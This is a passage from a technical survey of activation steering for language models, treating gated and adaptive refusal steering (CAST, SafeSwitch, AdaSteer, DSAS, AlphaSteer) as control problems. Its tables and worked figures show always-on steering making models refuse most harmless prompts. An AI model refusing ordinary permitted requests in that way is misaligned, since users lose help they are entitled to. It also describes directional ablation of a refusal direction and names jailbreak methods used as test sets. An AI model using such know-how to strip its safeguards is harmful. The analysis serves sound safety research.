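Raising the gain reduces the remaining error but cannot eliminate it while the loop stays stable. At the stability limit of 3.6, the formula gives an error of 0.05, so no stable gain brings the score above 0.95. A gain close to the limit is a poor choice because it improves the final value only slightly and causes a long oscillation.

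Feedback also narrows the differences between inputs that respond by different amounts to the same steering strength. With $d = 0$, the 0.5 in the first equation can be replaced with 0.25 for a less responsive input and 1 for a more responsive one. The constant strength leaves these inputs at 0.5 and 2, while with feedback at $K = 1$ they settle at 0.78 and 1.17.

However, the gain has to be safe for the most responsive input, which has an upper stability limit of 1.8, while the sluggish input would remain stable at gains up to 7.2. Gain scheduling in the industrial sense would help. With $K = 0.5$ for the responsive input and $K = 2$ for the sluggish one, both errors shrink to 0.3 times their previous value at each step. This only works if something measurable about the prompt predicts how responsive the model will be.

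Feedforward solves the example more neatly if the controller can measure $d$ in advance. Setting $u = 0.4 - 2d$ cancels the disturbance before it has any effect, so the score stays at 1. If the detector measures only half of the disturbance, the score settles at 0.75. Adding feedback with $K = 1$ raises it to 0.93.

The feedforward term does not appear in the multiplier, so a bad detector makes the output inaccurate but cannot make it unstable. *Feedforward and Ratio Control* derives the same property for linear systems in general. Open-loop gates have this advantage only as long as the controller does not affect the detector's reading.

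### Removing the remaining error

Proportional feedback leaves some error because its correction is a multiple of the error. If the score reached 1, the correction would vanish and the disturbance would push the score down again.

Integral action gets around this by adding up past errors. Let $s$ be the running sum, which grows by $e$ at each step, and set

$$u = 0.4 + Ke + K_I s.$$

If the system settles, $s$ stops changing. Since $s$ changes by $e$ at every step, $e$ must then be zero. Åström and Murray give the continuous-time version of this argument and point out that it makes no assumption about how the process responds. The process may be nonlinear, and the size of the disturbance can be unknown. The argument requires only that the system reaches a steady state.

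With $K = 1$ and $K_I = 0.2$, the disturbed score falls to 0.87, recovers to 0.96 after ten steps and reaches 0.996 after twenty. By the end, the sum contributes 0.2 to the steering strength, for a total of 0.6. Feedforward would have computed the same value from $d$, whereas integral action reaches it by repeated correction, without measuring $d$.

Åström and Murray show the practical benefit with a car's speed controller, which uses proportional and integral terms. When the driver raises the set speed from 25 to 30 meters per second, the car reaches the new speed in about five seconds whether it weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms, even though the controller never measures the weight.

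However, the proof requires the system to reach a steady state, which it may not do. With $K = 1$, the example is stable only for $K_I$ between 0 and 1.4, and above that the accumulated corrections produce growing swings. The proof also assumes a constant disturbance, but a text changes topic and tone. If the controller works from layer to layer, a twenty-step recovery would use up most of the 31 steps available in a 32-layer model.

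Integral action causes another problem when the steering strength is capped, as it must be to keep the text coherent. Suppose $u$ is capped at 0.5 in the example. Offsetting the disturbance takes a strength of 0.6, so the score stays at 0.75 and the sum of errors grows by 0.25 at every step without raising the strength. When the disturbance ends, the large sum keeps the strength at its cap and pushes the score past the target, toward 1.25, until negative errors have reduced the sum enough. Engineers call this integrator windup. Controllers with an integral term need protection against it, such as a rule that stops the sum from growing while the strength is at its cap.

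### Directional ablation and other hard cases

Directional ablation, the removal rule $h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$, looks a good deal like feedback. The edit depends on the activation, so it differs from token to token, and one can write it as a proportional correction with a setpoint of zero and a gain of one:

$$h' = h + K\,(0 - r \cdot h)\,r, \qquad K = 1.$$

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* proves more generally that the smallest edit bringing the score to any target $\beta^*$ is $(\beta^* - r \cdot h)\,r$. Any edit $z$ that reaches the target must satisfy $r \cdot z = \beta^* - r \cdot h$. Since $r$ has length one, the size of $r \cdot z$ is at most the length of $z$, and the two are equal only if $z$ lies along $r$. In the formality example, the activation (2, 1) needs a push of 5.8 along $r$ to reach the formal average of 7.8.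 When the target is zero, the smallest edit is directional ablation.

Ablation applied once, at one layer and for one token, is open-loop. The controller measures the score before the edit and does not measure it again afterward. If layer 11 writes the direction back into the residual stream, the edit at layer 10 stays the same. This is feedforward control, since the controller measures an incoming quantity and cancels it. Its model of the edit's effect is unusually good because the algebra guarantees that the score at that site will be exactly zero after the edit.

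Applying the same rule at every layer, as the work on a single refusal direction did, closes the loop because each measurement after the first follows an earlier edit. The measurement at layer 11, for example, includes whatever has reappeared since the removal at layer 10, and it sets the size of the next removal.

Dependence on the activation is therefore a poor criterion. *Local Linearity of LLMs* calls its own controller closed-loop because the edit depends on the activation that occurs, but ablation at a single site would also meet that standard. The controller also passes the stricter test, since it edits the last token at successive layers and takes each new reading after the edits at earlier layers. Its gains are computed in advance, as they are in most feedback controllers, but the activations must be read while the model runs. For this reason, the paper regards the PID method of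 Nguyen and colleagues, which computes its control signals offline, as effectively open-loop.

Whether steering with a detector is open-loop or closed-loop depends on where and when the detector reads. If it reads at layer 5 and the edit is made at layer 10, the reading cannot reflect the edit made for the same token, because information moves only from lower to higher layers within a forward pass. If the detector reads only the prompt, the steering stays open-loop for the whole reply.

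If the same detector keeps running while the model generates text, its reading at the twentieth token reflects the earlier edits, because they influenced which tokens the model generated. Those tokens are the only route by which the edits affect a detector at layer 5. The keys and values that layer 5 reads from the attention cache are computed from activations below the edit, so they carry no direct trace of it. A detector at layer 15 would pick up the edit directly, through the cache as well as through the tokens. The layer-5 scheme is thus open-loop from layer to layer and closed-loop from token to token, so calling a method "closed-loop" is not very informative without specifying whether the loop runs across layers or tokens.

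Such a loop can arise by accident, like the one through the vibration sensor. Suppose a gate turns refusal steering on when the recent text looks harmful. Once the model begins to refuse, the text looks harmless and the gate switches off, perhaps early enough for the model to comply after all. A different detector might react to the dangerous topic mentioned in the refusal and keep the steering on long after the user has changed the subject. Even a gate that reads only once per turn closes a loop across turns if it reads the whole conversation, because the conversation includes replies that it steered. The designer may have tested the gate only as a prompt classifier, which cannot reveal either fault.

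### What feedback cannot repair

Feedback relies on the sensor's reading, so errors in the reading lead to errors in steering. Suppose that polite wording adds 0.3 to the reading in the scalar example without changing the behavior of interest. A controller with integral action will bring the reading to 1 and the measured error to zero, but the true score will be 0.7. Raising the gain only makes the controller follow the false reading more closely. Random sensor errors also change the edits that a feedback controller makes, whereas they don't affect an always-on vector because it doesn't use a sensor.

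An accurate sensor can also be in the wrong place. Braun and colleagues found that always-on steering moved the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of their questions. If the response in the scalar example is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the multiplier becomes $0.8 + 0.5K$. Any gain of 0.4 or more then prevents the score from settling, and gains above 0.4 drive it away at an increasing rate, because each failed correction leads to a larger one. Integral action is unstable at any positive $K_I$. Feedback copes well with uncertainty about the size of an input's response but badly with uncertainty about its direction. A score read at the steered layer would hide the reversal, because the push always raises the score there.

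A feedback loop also can't correct its own setpoint. Any cheerful summary of the Finnair article had to be false, so a weaker fixed strength might have produced a better summary by falling short of the target. A feedback controller would have kept increasing the strength until the reading matched the target or the strength reached its cap.

Delay is the remaining limit, because a slow sensor forces weaker corrections. In the example, the largest stable gain falls from 3.6 to 2 if the controller works from a reading one step old, and to about 1.35 if the reading is two steps old. *Feedforward and Ratio Control* adds that a slow process under large and frequent disturbances may never settle, and that feedback is impossible without measuring the controlled variable during operation.

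Steering faces all of these difficulties when it targets a property of the finished reply. It may become clear that an answer gives real help with a weapon only after the model has generated the decisive sentence, and a correction at that point cannot remove it. A gate based on the prompt can act before the first token if the danger is evident from the prompt.

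## Switching steering on when a concept is detected

Lee and colleagues developed Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which checks the prompt once and then either steers the whole reply or leaves it unsteered. A condition vector detects a kind of request, such as a harmful one, and a behavior vector changes the reply, usually by making the model refuse. Because the two vectors are separate, a developer can reuse one refusal vector with many conditions.

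### Building the two vectors

Each vector needs its own contrast sets. For refusal, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, with 100 pairs of response openings, giving 10,000 pairs of examples. Each pair has one opening that refuses and one that complies. In one pair, "Explain dark matter" continues with either "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me". Both examples contain the same request, so its topic can't account for the difference in activations. Lee and colleagues averaged the activations over the opening words only.

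For the harm condition, a language model wrote 90 harmful prompts for each of the 45 categories in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Lee and colleagues paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random Alpaca instruction. This time they averaged the activations over all tokens to capture the whole prompt.

At each layer, the vector is the first principal component of the pooled and centered activations, meaning the direction along which they vary most. In the formality example, this gives (0.61, 0.79), almost the same as the (0.6, 0.8) from subtracting averages. The two methods can give different directions, however, because the principal component doesn't depend on which set each example came from. If prompts differ more in topic than in harmfulness, the component may reflect topic rather than harmfulness.

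### The cosine test and the search for a threshold

As the model reads the prompt, CAST averages the activations over the prompt's tokens at one chosen layer. Call this average $h$ and the condition vector $c$. The score is the cosine similarity between $h$ and its projection onto $c$, which simplifies to

$$s = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}.$$

CAST also applies a tanh function to the projection, which leaves small values almost unchanged. The behavior layers add $\alpha v$ to their activations only when $s$ falls on the triggering side of a threshold $\theta$.

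The score is the fraction of the activation's length that lies along the condition vector, in either direction, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the concept is present. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3 8B, CAST triggers refusal when the harm score at layer 7 is *below* 0.048. This can happen when prompts with and without the concept lie on the same side of zero. In the formality example, casual and formal prompts both have positive scores along $r$, so a gate for casual prompts would have to trigger on low scores.

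The right layer, threshold and direction of comparison are thus hard to guess, and Lee and colleagues find them by grid search. They try many combinations on the training prompts, using only the first half of the model's layers, and keep the one with the highest F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of triggering prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that trigger. The best harm thresholds ranged from 0.031 to 0.558 across seven models, so a threshold tuned on one model may not work well on another. Lee and colleagues chose the strength and layers of the behavior vector by hand. For Hermes, they added it at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 with a strength of 1.7. These layers come after the layer where the condition is checked, so steering can begin in the same forward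 pass that triggered it.

CAST tests the condition only on the first pass, when the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST also applies the behavior vector to every later token. IBM's code stores the result in a latch, a flag that nothing in the reply can change, and clears it before the next generation.

### Refusal rates with and without the gate

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

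| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always-on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always-on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
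| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

With always-on steering, most of these models refused almost everything, which made them nearly useless. Gating the steering kept most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all of the excess refusals of harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, which had extensive safety training, refused 76.2 and 88.4 percent of the harmful prompts without steering, and 2 and 3 percent of the harmless ones. CAST brought several weakly protected models into that range without retraining them.

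The test was favorable to the gate, though. The language model wrote the training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench prompts, so they covered every kind of harm in the test. The harmless prompts were also easy to recognize, because hardly any resembled a dangerous request. A typical one asks which continent Tunisia is in.

The method of counting refusals is also crude. A reply counted as a refusal if a classifier labeled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal", "violence" and "harm". A reply that complied with a violent request could therefore count as a refusal because of a single word. This probably matters more for the harmful prompts, and it may have inflated the unsteered refusal rates more than the steered ones.

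### From false triggers to refused requests

Suppose the gate triggers on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts. Let $r_1$ be the refusal rate among these triggered prompts and $r_0$ the refusal rate among the harmless prompts that don't trigger it. Out of $N$ harmless prompts, $fN$ trigger the gate and produce $fNr_1$ refusals. The other $(1-f)N$ produce $(1-f)Nr_0$ refusals. Adding these and dividing by $N$ gives the harmless refusal rate:

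$$R = (1-f)\,r_0 + f\,r_1.$$

The formula separates refusals caused by false triggers from those that would have happened without steering. The unsteered Qwen refused no harmless prompts, so $r_0 = 0$. If the harmless prompts that triggered the gate respond to steering like harmless prompts in general, $r_1$ is 96.4 percent and the false-trigger rate $f$ is about 2.3 percent. OLMo's harmless refusal rate under CAST was almost three times Qwen's, but most of those refusals would have happened without steering, and the same approximation puts its false-trigger rate at 0.9 percent. Zephyr had the highest false-trigger rate, at about 7 percent.

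A low false-trigger rate can still produce many unnecessary refusals when harmful requests are rare. If 1 percent of 10,000 requests were harmful, then at Qwen's measured rates CAST would increase the number of harmful requests refused by 45, from about 46 to 91. It would also refuse 2.2 percent of the 9,900 harmless requests, or about 218, while the unsteered model would refuse none. CAST would therefore refuse nearly five more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refused. Hermes would refuse 64 more harmful requests and 139 more harmless ones, and OLMo would refuse 33 more harmful requests and 79 more harmless ones.

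Qwen's 2.2 percent is 11 refusals out of 500, so sampling error alone could put the number of harmless refusals in this example anywhere from about 120 to 390. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, since one answer about a weapon can do far more damage than five refused recipes. Always-on steering would refuse about 54 more harmful requests than the unsteered model, but also about 9,500 harmless ones.

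The best threshold also depends on the base rate of harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues tuned the gate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful prompts are rarer in ordinary use, so false triggers matter more there, and a threshold tuned on realistic traffic would be stricter. Qwen's gate caught about 83 percent of harmful prompts, assuming the model refused the missed prompts at its usual rate. With a false-trigger rate of 2.3 percent, the gate's F1 score is 0.90 on a balanced set. If 1 percent of requests were harmful, the score would fall to 0.40, because only about a quarter of the prompts that triggered the gate would be harmful.

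### Combining conditions and restricting a model to one topic

"Harmful" is a broad category, and a company may want to refuse only some kinds of request. CAST allows a rule such as "refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Each condition has its own vector, layer and threshold, and meeting any one condition can trigger the same refusal vector.

To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 Alpaca prompts to fit five categories: sexual content, legal opinion, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" in the crime version. The similar sentence structure makes it harder for a condition vector to rely on superficial differences. They used 700 prompts per category to build the vectors and 500 to test them. The method could add refusals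 in chosen categories, and subtracting the refusal vector could remove them in others. Doing both at once worked less well, because rules for removing refusals could conflict with rules for adding them.

A rule that joins conditions with "or" triggers falsely whenever any one of them does, so its false-trigger rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the rates. If five conditions each trigger on 2 percent of harmless prompts, together they could make the model refuse up to 10 percent of those prompts.

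A developer can also reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything except health questions, without needing a vector for each excluded topic. Such a rule also triggered refusals on topics that were absent from the training data, including gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. Because the rule checks only whether a prompt resembles the permitted topic, not whether it matches a known category of harm, the model tends to refuse unfamiliar requests.

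How well this works depends on how distinctive the permitted topic is. Restricting the model to hate speech blocked other requests more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues used a separate model to convert prompts into vectors that represent their meaning, and found that the method worked better for permitted topics that were farther, on average, from the others. This makes sense because the gate has to separate the permitted topic from everything else, and questions about law overlap with questions about health, money and crime. The evidence covers only five permitted topics, but it is discouraging for practical use because companies are more likely to want a model restricted to legal questions than one restricted to hate speech.

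### Gates built on trained probes

A simple detector can consist of a single direction and a threshold. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead uses small neural networks as probes, and is designed to avoid intervening when the model would refuse on its own.

They reason that a harmful reply requires both a harmful request and a model willing to comply. One probe estimates the probability that the request is unsafe, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. The system multiplies them:

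$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{unsafe request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}.$$

The system multiplies the probability that a request is unsafe by the probability that the model will comply, and intervenes if the product exceeds 0.5. For example, if a request is 90 percent likely to be unsafe and the model is 30 percent likely to comply, the product is 0.27 and the system does not intervene. Combining two probes scored at least 4 F1 points higher than using a single probe for harmful replies.

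The harmfulness probe works best before the reply begins, because the request is already complete and generated tokens only make its harmfulness harder to detect. The compliance probe works better after the model has started to answer. In their main experiments, Han and colleagues let the unsteered model generate three tokens before deciding whether to intervene. The decision is still open-loop because steering has not affected those tokens.

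The intervention replaces the model's output head, the matrix that turns the last activation into scores for possible next tokens. Ordinary activation steering changes the activations instead. Han and colleagues trained the replacement head on explanatory refusals written by GPT-4, updating less than 6 percent of the model's parameters. Comparing the gated head with an always-on version still isolates the gate's contribution. In the table, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and XSTest contains safe requests that look harmful.

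| Model and method | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | XSTest score, higher is better | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.1 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3 | 36.5 | 66.9 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Ministral 8B, original | 80.9 | 79.0 | 58.4 |
| Refusal head always on | 0.8 | 2.0 | 25.1 |
| SafeSwitch | 7.6 | 55.5 | 58.4 |

General knowledge was unaffected, presumably because trivia questions almost never triggered the gate. XSTest was much harder, and SafeSwitch lowered the score on it by 9 to 23.5 points across four models. If the score is the percentage of safe requests answered, the false-trigger rate must have been at least as large as the drop, since each false trigger can add at most one refusal. CAST's false-trigger rates of a few percent came from far easier prompts, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle XSTest.

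An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), analyzes the probes' mistakes. The probes raised false alarms over factual questions about historical events, questions about violent games and films, and sensitive words in normal contexts. They missed requests on topics they did not classify as sensitive, such as promoting a religion, and unsafe questions hidden among safe ones. Han and colleagues suspect that reading only the final token loses information from earlier in the prompt. CAST instead averages over all tokens, so a single dangerous sentence in a long, harmless prompt barely changes the average.

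Part of the problem may be that the probes read the residual stream. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao argue that it mixes too many kinds of information for reliable gating. They instead read a layer's MLP output before it is added to the residual stream, arguing that this output reflects the intent of a request more clearly.

### Gates built on sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to separate mixed information, because they convert an activation into a list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how to steer a model by finding a feature that is active in text about the relevant topic, setting it to a chosen value, and converting the edited list back into an activation.

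The same kind of feature can also control *when* to steer. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers GPT-2 and Gemma away from toxic language only at tokens where a toxicity feature exceeds 0.1. The threshold needs little tuning because the feature is close to zero except in a few sequences related to toxicity. This sparsity makes it harder to choose a steering strength. The feature's average value was too close to zero to be a useful scale, so the paper scaled the steering vector by the maximum value instead.

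Eshraghi and colleagues also build a gate from autoencoder features, but they reduce the computation by combining several features into one direction in advance. The gate then needs only a dot product at each token and never runs the autoencoder during generation. It turns steering on for the tokens least aligned with the desired behavior, using a threshold set so that a chosen fraction of tokens qualifies. *GAPS* (2026) gates each dimension of the activation separately, steering a dimension only when its current value is more typical of the undesired examples than of the desired ones.

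Gates that read every token suit faults that appear in only part of a reply, such as one insult in an otherwise polite paragraph. A gate that reads only the prompt would either miss the insult or steer the whole paragraph. Unlike a prompt gate, a per-token gate forms a closed loop, because steering at one token can change what the gate reads at later tokens.

### Flicker and latching

A gate that reads every token can flicker, switching on and off repeatedly, when its score stays close to the threshold. The margins can be very small. *CAST*, a demonstration notebook by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, prints the scores for a gate that makes Hermes refuse legal questions and triggers below 0.038. Four legal prompts scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and four others between 0.039 and 0.042. A request for a short story about a dog scored 0.0394, so a drop of less than 4 percent would have triggered a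 refusal.

CAST takes only one reading, so steering can't flicker on and off within a reply. If it took a new reading at every token and got 0.0378, 0.0383, 0.0376 and 0.0382, steering would go on, off, on and off again, although the readings hardly changed. The model might begin to refuse, return to the task and then apologize. Steering can also cause flicker by pushing the reading past the threshold, which switches the gate off until the reading drifts back and the cycle repeats. Eshraghi and colleagues note that a gate with no memory can't distinguish a brief dip from a lasting drift.

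Latching removes flicker by making the decision final. It also prevents a refusal from switching off the gate that caused it. However, a mistake then lasts for the whole reply. CAST applies the refusal vector at every token if a harmless prompt triggers it, and it does not check again if it misses a harmful prompt. A gate that checks only the prompt also cannot detect when a reply becomes dangerous halfway through.

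A developer could instead check every token and latch at the first trigger. This catches trouble that develops late, but it gives the gate many more chances to make a false alarm. If each harmless token has probability $q$ of triggering the gate, and the errors are independent, the chance that a reply of $T$ tokens triggers it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^T.$$

With $q$ at one in a thousand and a reply of 500 tokens, that comes to 39 percent. The actual figure would be lower, because neighboring tokens have similar activations and so real errors cluster. A detector with a low error rate per token can still be unacceptable if it latches.

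Thermostats avoid rapid switching by using separate thresholds for turning on and off, which engineers call hysteresis. A legal gate could switch on below 0.037 and off only above 0.040. Small fluctuations would then have no effect, but steering could still end when the topic clearly changed. A wider gap between the thresholds makes steering end later. Varying the steering strength gradually with the reading also softens the transition.

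### Why steer once the detector has triggered?

If the detector can recognize a harmful request, the system can return a fixed refusal or send the request to a more cautious model instead of steering. The same detector might work for both approaches. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models Activation* reports that a simple linear classifier on one layer's activations can enforce safety without changing the model's weights. A fixed refusal has no steering strength to tune, can't turn into gibberish, and avoids the computation needed to generate a reply.

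For plain refusal, this objection is strong. Even always-on steering got Danube to refuse only 77 percent of harmful prompts, whereas a fixed message would refuse every prompt that triggered the gate, which sets $r_1$ to 1 in the formula. Steered refusals can also be less clear than a prewritten sentence. In the notebook, a request to design a virtual legal assistant got a reply that began "I am not an AI, but I can provide you with information". The one advantage of imperfect steering is that the model still answers some harmless prompts that wrongly trigger the gate.

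The main argument for steering over a fixed message is that steering can produce behaviors other than refusal. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (2025) uses a separate vector for each category of risk to guide the model toward a safe answer that stays on topic. A fixed message can't do this, nor can it remove one insult from a paragraph. False triggers also matter less when the steered behavior is mild, because the model still answers a harmless question, only slightly more carefully.

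SafeSwitch offers a weaker version of this reply because it still refuses, though it explains why. As judged by GPT-4, the share of refusals that gave reasons and suggestions rose from 33 to 70 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 33 to 80 percent on Yi 1.5 9B. On the other two models, it was already about 95 percent.

Routing the request to a second model is a stronger alternative to steering, because the second model can also explain itself or give a safe partial answer. However, it has to process the prompt again, and the operator has to keep it running, whereas steering and SafeSwitch continue from the computation the first model has already done. An even simpler alternative would use the same detector to insert a written instruction, such as a request to answer cautiously. Han and colleagues tested a safety prompt, but they applied it to every request. It cut Ministral's XSTest score from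 79 to 11, much as an always-on vector might. Inserting the prompt only when the detector triggers would be a fairer comparison, since both methods would then make the same detection errors and differ only in what happens after a trigger.

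## Setting the strength of steering from the input

A gate steers every prompt that triggers it with the same strength, although some prompts need far more steering than others. Several methods replace the on-off decision with a rule that computes a strength, or a direction, from the activation. These methods are gain schedules in the loose sense described above, and usually have no feedback controller.

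An ideal rule would set the steering strength for each input to the input's distance from the target divided by its response to one unit of steering. Both quantities are hard to measure from a model's internals, so each method uses a proxy, such as a probe's confidence or the activation's position along some direction. The method works only if the proxy rises and falls with the strength needed.

### Scaling the edit by a probe's output

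Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a method (DSAS) that sits on top of an existing steering method. At every steered layer, a probe reads each token's activation and returns a number $g(h)$ between 0 and 1. If $T(h)$ is the activation after the full edit, DSAS moves only part of the way there:

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h), \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}.$$

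For plain vector addition, this reduces to $h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$. The developer still chooses $\alpha$, and the probe determines how much of it is applied to each token.

For their toxicity experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic target and 32 non-toxic control sentences. They computed the steering vector from the toxic and target sentences and trained the probe on the toxic and control sentences. The separate control set matters when the desired behavior is narrow. For example, if the targets were all refusals, a probe trained to tell toxic text from the targets would learn nothing about ordinary text.

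Because they had no labels for individual tokens, they trained the probe on each sentence's average activation and then applied it to single tokens. They tested this on posts in which people had marked the toxic words. The probe gave a toxic token a higher reading than a non-toxic token from the toxic posts 70 to 76 percent of the time, which is better than chance (50 percent) but far from enough to pick out the exact words.

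The next table gives the percentage of toxic completions on prompts designed to provoke them. LinEAS is a steering method that learns a rescaling and a shift for each dimension. Every method ran at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5 percent or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3 percent.

| Model | Unsteered | Vector addition | Vector addition with DSAS | LinEAS | LinEAS with DSAS |
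|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 |

DSAS helped in every pairing, mainly because it allowed a larger $\alpha$. At the usual strength, scaling by a number below 1 only weakens the steering, and toxicity rose slightly. But since DSAS steers ordinary text very little, the developer can raise $\alpha$ well past the point where constant steering would have damaged that text.

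DSAS meets the test for closed-loop control, both across layers and across tokens. The probe at each layer reads an activation that edits at earlier layers have already changed, and each new token follows steered text. DSAS has no setpoint, though, so the steering only weakens as the edits take effect. Suppose the probe's raw score, $\theta \cdot h + b$, starts at 2, a full edit lowers it by 3, and the score otherwise stays the same from layer to layer. The first four steering strengths are then 0.88, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.10, whereas constant steering would apply full strength each time.

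### Two fitted lines for refusal

DSAS does not measure how much steering each prompt needs. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured this for harmful prompts that a model had answered, by steering each one toward refusal at a range of strengths and recording the strength at which the model refused. It then compared these strengths with the position of each prompt's activations before steering.

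Let $m$ be the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answers. The refusal direction $d_r$ runs from $m$ to the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. A prompt's position along this direction is $p_r = (h - m)\cdot d_r$. The strength needed rose almost linearly as the position became more negative, so AdaSteer uses a line:

$$\alpha_r = w_r\, p_r + b_r.$$

This reading alone is not enough, because harmless prompts can also lie far from refusal. AdaSteer therefore has a second direction, $d_c$, which runs from $m$ to the average for harmless prompts that the model answers. A second line, $\alpha_c = w_c\, p_c + b_c$, sets a compliance strength from the position $p_c$ along $d_c$. Zhao and colleagues fitted this line the same way, on harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. They then adjusted both lines by grid search, using a small set of jailbreaks, which are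 prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

The averages below cover the prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered without steering. GCG, AutoDAN and ReNeLLM are jailbreak methods, and AlpacaEval is a set of ordinary instructions.

| Prompts | Position toward refusal | Refusal strength | Position toward harmlessness | Compliance strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
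| ReNeLLM | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| XSTest (harmless) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval (harmless) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

On the refusal reading alone, an ordinary instruction would get a slightly stronger push toward refusal than a GCG attack. The second reading separates them. (For one more attack, AIM, the paper lists a refusal strength of −0.21. Attacks at similar positions get about 0.2, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.)

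Zhao and colleagues describe this as steering along two directions, but their formula for the compliance vector projects $d_c$ onto $d_r$. The vector is $(d_r \cdot d_c)\,d_r$, which lies along the refusal direction, so the whole edit simplifies to

$$h' = h + \big[\alpha_r + \alpha_c\,(d_r \cdot d_c)\big]\, d_r.$$

The harmlessness reading changes only how far the activation moves along the refusal direction, so AdaSteer uses two inputs to set a single steering strength.

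Across seven kinds of jailbreak, AdaSteer raised the average share of attacks that failed from 41.4 to 91.7 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 30.3 to 85.9 percent on Gemma 2 9B. On two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen's rate of full answers fell from 95.0 to 91.1 percent, while Gemma's rose from 86.3 to 92.8 percent. Without AdaSteer's compliance term, Llama stopped about as many attacks, but its rate of full answers to the harmless prompts fell from 97.8 to 74.4 percent.

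AdaSteer computes both strengths from the prompt and then applies them at every layer and token. The readings come before the edits, so this is feedforward control. AdaSteer is the closest of the methods in this section to an engineer's lookup table, because its rule is based on measurements of the right setting at many operating points.

### A map that gives nearly zero on harmless activations

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the whole edit from the activation by multiplying it by a matrix $\Delta$:

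$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta h.$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. To secure the first property, they use the null space of a sample of harmless activations, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and discards the rest. AlphaSteer writes $\Delta = MP$ and chooses $M$ to minimize

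$$\lVert M P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert M P \rVert^2.$$

Here the columns of $H_m$ are the activations of harmful prompts, every column of $R$ is a copy of $r$, and $\mu$ sets the penalty on large entries. The solution has a closed form, so it needs no iterative training.

A small example shows how this protects harmless prompts. Suppose activations have three entries, and the sampled harmless ones are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). They all have a zero in third place, so only the third axis is perpendicular to them. Let $r$ = (2, 0, 2), and let the one sampled harmful prompt have activation (1, 1, 2). Leaving out the penalty, the smallest matrix that does the job is

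$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

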